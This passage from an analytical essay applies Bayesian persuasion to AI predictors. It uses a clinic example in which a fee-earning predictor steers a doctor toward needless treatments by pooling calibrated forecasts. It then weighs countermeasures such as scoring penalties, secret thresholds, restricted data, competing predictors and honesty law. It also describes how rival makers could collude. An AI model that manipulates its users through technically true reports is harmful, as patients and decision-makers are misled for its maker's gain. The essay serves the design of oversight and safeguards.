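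If the predictor's maker still earns a fee for each treatment, the penalty for a worse score has to outweigh the fee. The predictor can gain a treatment by pooling, with the least damage to its score, if it reports one patient at 30% and one at 50% as "40%". The doctor would have treated the second patient anyway, so this gains one treatment. It adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to the summed Brier score, so the penalty per unit of score must be more than 50 times the fee.

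A smaller penalty still prevents some steering. The table shows the best calibrated reports for the maker at each level.

| Penalty per unit of summed score | Treated | Added to summed score | Doctor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 fees | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| 20 to 50 fees | 50 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 4.8 to 20 fees | 60 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Less than 4.8 fees | 70 | 3.0 | 0 |

These figures assume that a calibration check keeps the predictor truthful. Without one, the predictor could report a single patient at 30% as "40%" and lose only 0.01, so the penalty would have to exceed 100 times the fee.

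No finite penalty prevents steering in every clinic. If one patient's risk is d below the threshold and another's is d above it, pooling them adds only 2d² to the score. To prevent this for two patients at 39% and 41%, the penalty would have to exceed 5,000 fees. But the doctor loses only 0.01 by treating the patient at 39%, so the steering that remains possible under a heavy penalty does little harm per patient.

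A more serious problem is that the overseer has to find out which patients were ill, including those the doctor did not treat. Otherwise, a reward meant to depend only on accuracy also depends on the doctor's actions. Suppose the clinic tests only the patients it treats and counts nothing for the others. An honest report of "50%" then adds 0.25 to the expected score, where lower is better, while a report of "38%" adds nothing because the doctor leaves that patient untreated. The predictor gets its best total score by reporting a probability below 40% for every patient, and nobody gets treatment.

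A forecast also gets the same accuracy score whether it is worded as "a 30% chance of illness" or "a 70% chance of no illness". If the doctor reacts to wording, the overseer would need to fix the format as well.

### Hiding the doctor's threshold

The predictor's best grouping depends on the doctor's threshold, so the clinic could keep the threshold secret. How much this helps depends on how well the predictor can guess it. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) analyses a receiver with two actions and private preferences. In a working-paper version (Kolotilin and colleagues, 2016), the payoff from acting is the state minus the receiver's private threshold, which matches the clinic's p − 0.4.

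Suppose the predictor treats every treatment threshold from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each patient's chance of treatment then equals their reported risk, so a patient reported at 40% has a 40% chance. The expected number of treatments is therefore the sum of the reported risks. That sum is 31 under every calibrated format, so the maker gains nothing by steering.

Other beliefs about the threshold can favour openness or silence. In the table, "mostly high" means that a threshold's probability density is proportional to the threshold, and "mostly low" is the mirror image.

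| What the predictor believes about thresholds | Expected treatments, exact forecasts | Expected treatments, "31%" for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 31 | 31 |
| Mostly high | 14.5 | 9.6 |
| Mostly low | 47.5 | 52.4 |

Kolotilin and colleagues show that, for a sender who cares only about the action, full disclosure is best for every possible mix of cases exactly when the density of the decision-maker's threshold rises throughout. When the density falls throughout, revealing nothing is best. For many common distributions, including bell-shaped ones, the sender does best by reporting low states exactly and pooling everything above some cut-off. Hiding the threshold can therefore backfire on the decision-maker. If most doctors are eager to treat, the predictor reports "31%" for everyone, so the clinic's doctor, whose threshold is 40%, treats nobody and gains nothing from the prediction.

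Keeping the threshold slightly secret achieves very little. If the predictor knows that the threshold is between 39% and 41%, it can safely aim for 41%, which still gets 67 patients treated and leaves the doctor a gain of only 0.9. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) prove in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* that, for almost all persuasion problems with finitely many states and actions, a small enough uncertainty about the receiver's preferences barely changes what the sender can get.

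They also give an exception, in which a job candidate who is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified chooses who will write her references. She values a long-term contract at 1 and a short-term one at 0.1. If the recruiter is exactly indifferent between the two contracts for a candidate known to be qualified, and breaks ties in her favour, she can expect a value of 0.5. If the recruiter prefers the short-term contract by even a tiny amount, no reference can get her the long-term one, and she can expect less than 0.1. The exception doesn't apply to the clinic's doctor, because the predictor can always raise the group's average a little to allow for doubt.

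*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) considers a sender that doesn't know how likely the receiver's different preferences are. It measures the sender's regret, the most it could lose compared with a sender that knew the receiver's preferences. If the sender knows only which states make acting more attractive, it can keep this loss to at most 1/e, or about 37 percentage points in the probability of persuading the receiver. Without that knowledge, the loss can approach 100 points as the number of possible states grows.

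The clinic's predictor can use the fact that every doctor would rather treat a patient at 80% risk than one at 10%, so the first result applies. Its safest strategy is to put a random share of patients, from 37% to 100%, into a high-risk group and report the group's average risk. Smaller shares are more likely. The doctor with the 40% threshold would treat about 33 patients on average instead of 70, and would gain about 2.3. Secrecy can therefore protect a doctor quite well against a predictor that hedges against every possibility, though a predictor that guesses may do better for its maker.

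The threshold is also hard to keep secret for long. A predictor that learns which patients received treatment can work out that this doctor treats at 50% but not at 30%. To prevent this, the clinic would also have to withhold its treatment records, which would make it harder for the predictor to learn from the clinic's results.

### Limiting what the predictor knows

The overseer could instead withhold patient data from the predictor. If the predictor could only separate patients at 50% or more from the rest, it could get 58 patients treated instead of 70. But the doctor's gain would still be zero, because the 28 extra treatments would cancel the gain from the other 30.

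*Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (Ichihashi, 2019) proves that when the receiver has two actions and the sender prefers the same one in every state, restricting the sender's information can reduce the sender's payoff but never changes the receiver's. A maker who cares only about fees is this kind of sender.

Restrictions can help when the maker also cares about the patients. Suppose the maker values the doctor's gain but also earns a fee worth 0.2 per treatment on the same scale. With all the fine forecasts available, it wants the doctor to treat everyone above 20%. The predictor gets 60 patients treated, and the doctor gains 3.

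Now suppose the overseer withholds from the predictor the test result that separates patients at 30% risk from those at 10%. To the predictor, all 70 of these patients have a risk of about 19%. Treating one of them is worth 0.19 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.01 to the maker, so the maker prefers that they not be treated. The predictor therefore reports the two groups honestly, and the doctor's gain rises from 3 to 6.

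Ichihashi shows how to find the best restriction in such cases, using a reversed game in which the receiver controls the information and the sender takes the decision. Whenever a restriction can help the receiver, the best one limits the sender to the information that the receiver would choose to provide in the reversed game. In the clinic, the doctor in effect persuades the predictor not to recommend needless treatments.

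This works only if the overseer knows the maker's interests precisely. If the fee were worth 0.25 instead of 0.2, treating a patient at 19% would be worth about +0.04 to the maker. The predictor would then add 28 of these patients to the treated group, and the restriction would lower the doctor's gain from 3 to 0. Withholding the test also deprives the colleague with the 20% threshold of a gain of 3, because that colleague needs to distinguish patients at 30% from those at 10%.

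### Consulting predictors with different aims

The clinic could also buy a second predictor whose maker earns a fee for each patient left untreated. Suppose both predictors have the same fine-grained forecasts. If the first reports "40%" for 70 patients, the second can identify the 40 of them whose risks are only 10% or 30%. If the second reports "31%" for everyone, the first can identify the 30 patients at 50% and 80%. Neither can take back information the other has supplied, so the only stable outcome is that the doctor treats the same 30 patients as with exact forecasts.

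*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds that competition between senders can increase or decrease how much they reveal. Whether competition is sure to be at least as informative as collusion, whatever the senders want, depends on the signals available to each sender. In the clinic, a second predictor without the test that separates 10% from 30% could not show the doctor which patients in the "40%" group were at 10%.

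Sellers can also compete by each describing their own product, as rival drug makers do. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses similar senders who compete for one receiver by disclosing the quality of their proposals. Each sender discloses more as the number of competitors grows, and disclosure becomes complete in the limit.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when several misaligned AI systems can serve a person as well as one perfectly aligned system. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the systems' goals comes close to the person's own. In mathematical terms, the person's utility lies near the convex hull of the systems' utilities. For every action a and outcome y,

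|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε,

where u is the person's utility, Uᵢ is the utility of system i, the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, and c is a constant.

One example is a doctor who consults several medical language models. Each model's objective favours better treatments but also drugs from the company that sponsors it. Because a sale for one company is a lost sale for another, the biases can cancel out in the average if all the relevant companies have a model on the market.

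Collina and colleagues prove that the person then loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned system. This holds in any Nash equilibrium, meaning any situation in which no provider can gain by changing its system alone. It also requires that an aligned system could tell the person the best action. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose one provider switched to the reports that are best for the person. The person would take the same actions whichever provider made the switch.
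2. In equilibrium, no provider gains from switching.
3. The weighted average of the providers' payoffs therefore doesn't rise after the switch either.
4. That average is within ε of the person's own payoff, apart from the constant c, so the person couldn't gain more than 2ε from the switch.

In the clinic, an ε of 0.01 per patient would allow the doctor to lose up to 2 of the 6 that could be gained from 100 patients. The theorem doesn't cover the two fee-earning makers, because no average of their payoffs depends on whether a patient is ill. They keep each other honest only because one loses whenever the other gains.

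Collina and colleagues also analyse a person who tries every system and then uses only the best one. In equilibrium, this person does nearly as well as with an aligned system, and the result doesn't require the extra condition on what an aligned system could communicate. A clinic using this approach would have to compare predictors by the doctor's gain, since calibration would not distinguish exact forecasts from a forecast of "40%" for each of 70 patients.

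Their experiments test whether the condition on the average is realistic. In one, a language model with a particular prompt stood in for a human and rated 1,000 ethical scenarios, and 100 rewordings of the prompt produced imperfect copies. A similar test used film ratings, with average human ratings as the target, and another used people's and language models' answers to opinion surveys. In all three, the best weighted average matched the target much better than any single model did. In simulations where systems competed to be chosen, the person did at least as well as the theory predicted.

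These results support the condition more than the use of competition as a safeguard in practice. Rewording a prompt produces scattered errors that tend to cancel out, but errors that all developers share do not. If the makers of ten predictors all earned fees for treatments, every predictor could report "40%" for the same 70 patients, and no maker would gain by revealing more.

Makers with opposed interests might also collude, since a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one maker changing its strategy alone. Suppose the maker who favours treatment earns 3 per treated patient and its rival earns 1 per untreated patient. If exact forecasts lead to 30 of 100 patients being treated, the two makers earn 90 + 70 = 160 in total. If 70 were treated, they would earn 210 + 30 = 240, so the first could pay the second to keep quiet.

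A predictor that can anticipate a rival's advice may try to cancel it out. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser whose client sometimes also asks a personal AI. The adviser knows what the AI will recommend, and the client takes both recommendations as honest. Suppose the adviser wants the client to estimate 60, the AI will say 30, and the client averages the recommendations it receives. If the client always asks the AI, the adviser can get that estimate by saying 90. If the client asks only half the time, the adviser's best choice is 66, which leads to an estimate of 66 without the AI and 48 with it.

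The adviser ends up furthest from its target when it can't tell whether the client will consult the AI. A clinic could therefore decide at random whether to consult its second predictor. The adviser in the model can make false statements, so a predictor that has to stay calibrated would have less room to exaggerate.

### Honesty rules and the law

Written rules can directly forbid steering if they describe it well enough. A ban on false statements doesn't cover any of the clinic's calibrated formats. A stricter rule might forbid a predictor from creating false impressions with technically true statements. Such rules could go in a hospital's contract or in the documents AI developers publish on how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec.

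The stricter rule would forbid a predictor from saying "between 30% and 80%" only for patients at 30%, because an unsuspecting doctor would overestimate their risk. An overseer could prove a violation by asking doctors what risk they understood and comparing their answers with the share of those patients who were ill. But the rule would not forbid published bands, which give an informed doctor no false impression, even if the maker chose the cutoffs to earn fees.

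Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act is broader in one respect, because its test includes the effect on decisions. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

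A randomised comparison of formats could show that the 30% cut leads to 30 treatments the doctor would not otherwise have given. The other elements would be harder to prove. The maker could argue that a published band is not a manipulative technique, and that the doctor is better informed with the bands than without a predictor. Design records showing that the maker chose the cut for the fees it would bring in would weaken the first argument. Whether the harm was significant would depend on the treatment, since needless chemotherapy does much more harm than needless vitamins. A prediction set that is wider than necessary raises the same questions if it leads to needless biopsies.

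In US securities law, Rule 10b-5 forbids omitting a material fact needed to keep a statement from being misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this part of the rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. A predictor that reports a band or a pooled average has made a statement, so under a similar rule its omissions would not count as pure silence.

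Suppose a financial platform reports a 15% chance of default for every bond in a group, although its fine-grained forecasts are 5% for eight of every nine bonds and 95% for the ninth. An investor who buys the ninth bond could argue that "15%" was a half-truth because the platform left out its 95% forecast. The platform's records would be the natural evidence. A private investor would also have to prove, among other things, the platform's state of mind and that they relied on the statement. The doctrine applies to securities, so it would not help the clinic's doctor.

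The platform could probably avoid the charge by explaining that "15%" is an average over bonds whose forecasts run from 5% to 95%. The statement would no longer mislead, but the investor still couldn't tell which bonds were risky. The clinic's predictor could add a similar note to its "40%" label, and a doctor who understood it would still treat all 70 patients. To prevent this, a rule would have to require the predictor to report the fine forecast or use a format that leads to the same actions as the fine forecast would.
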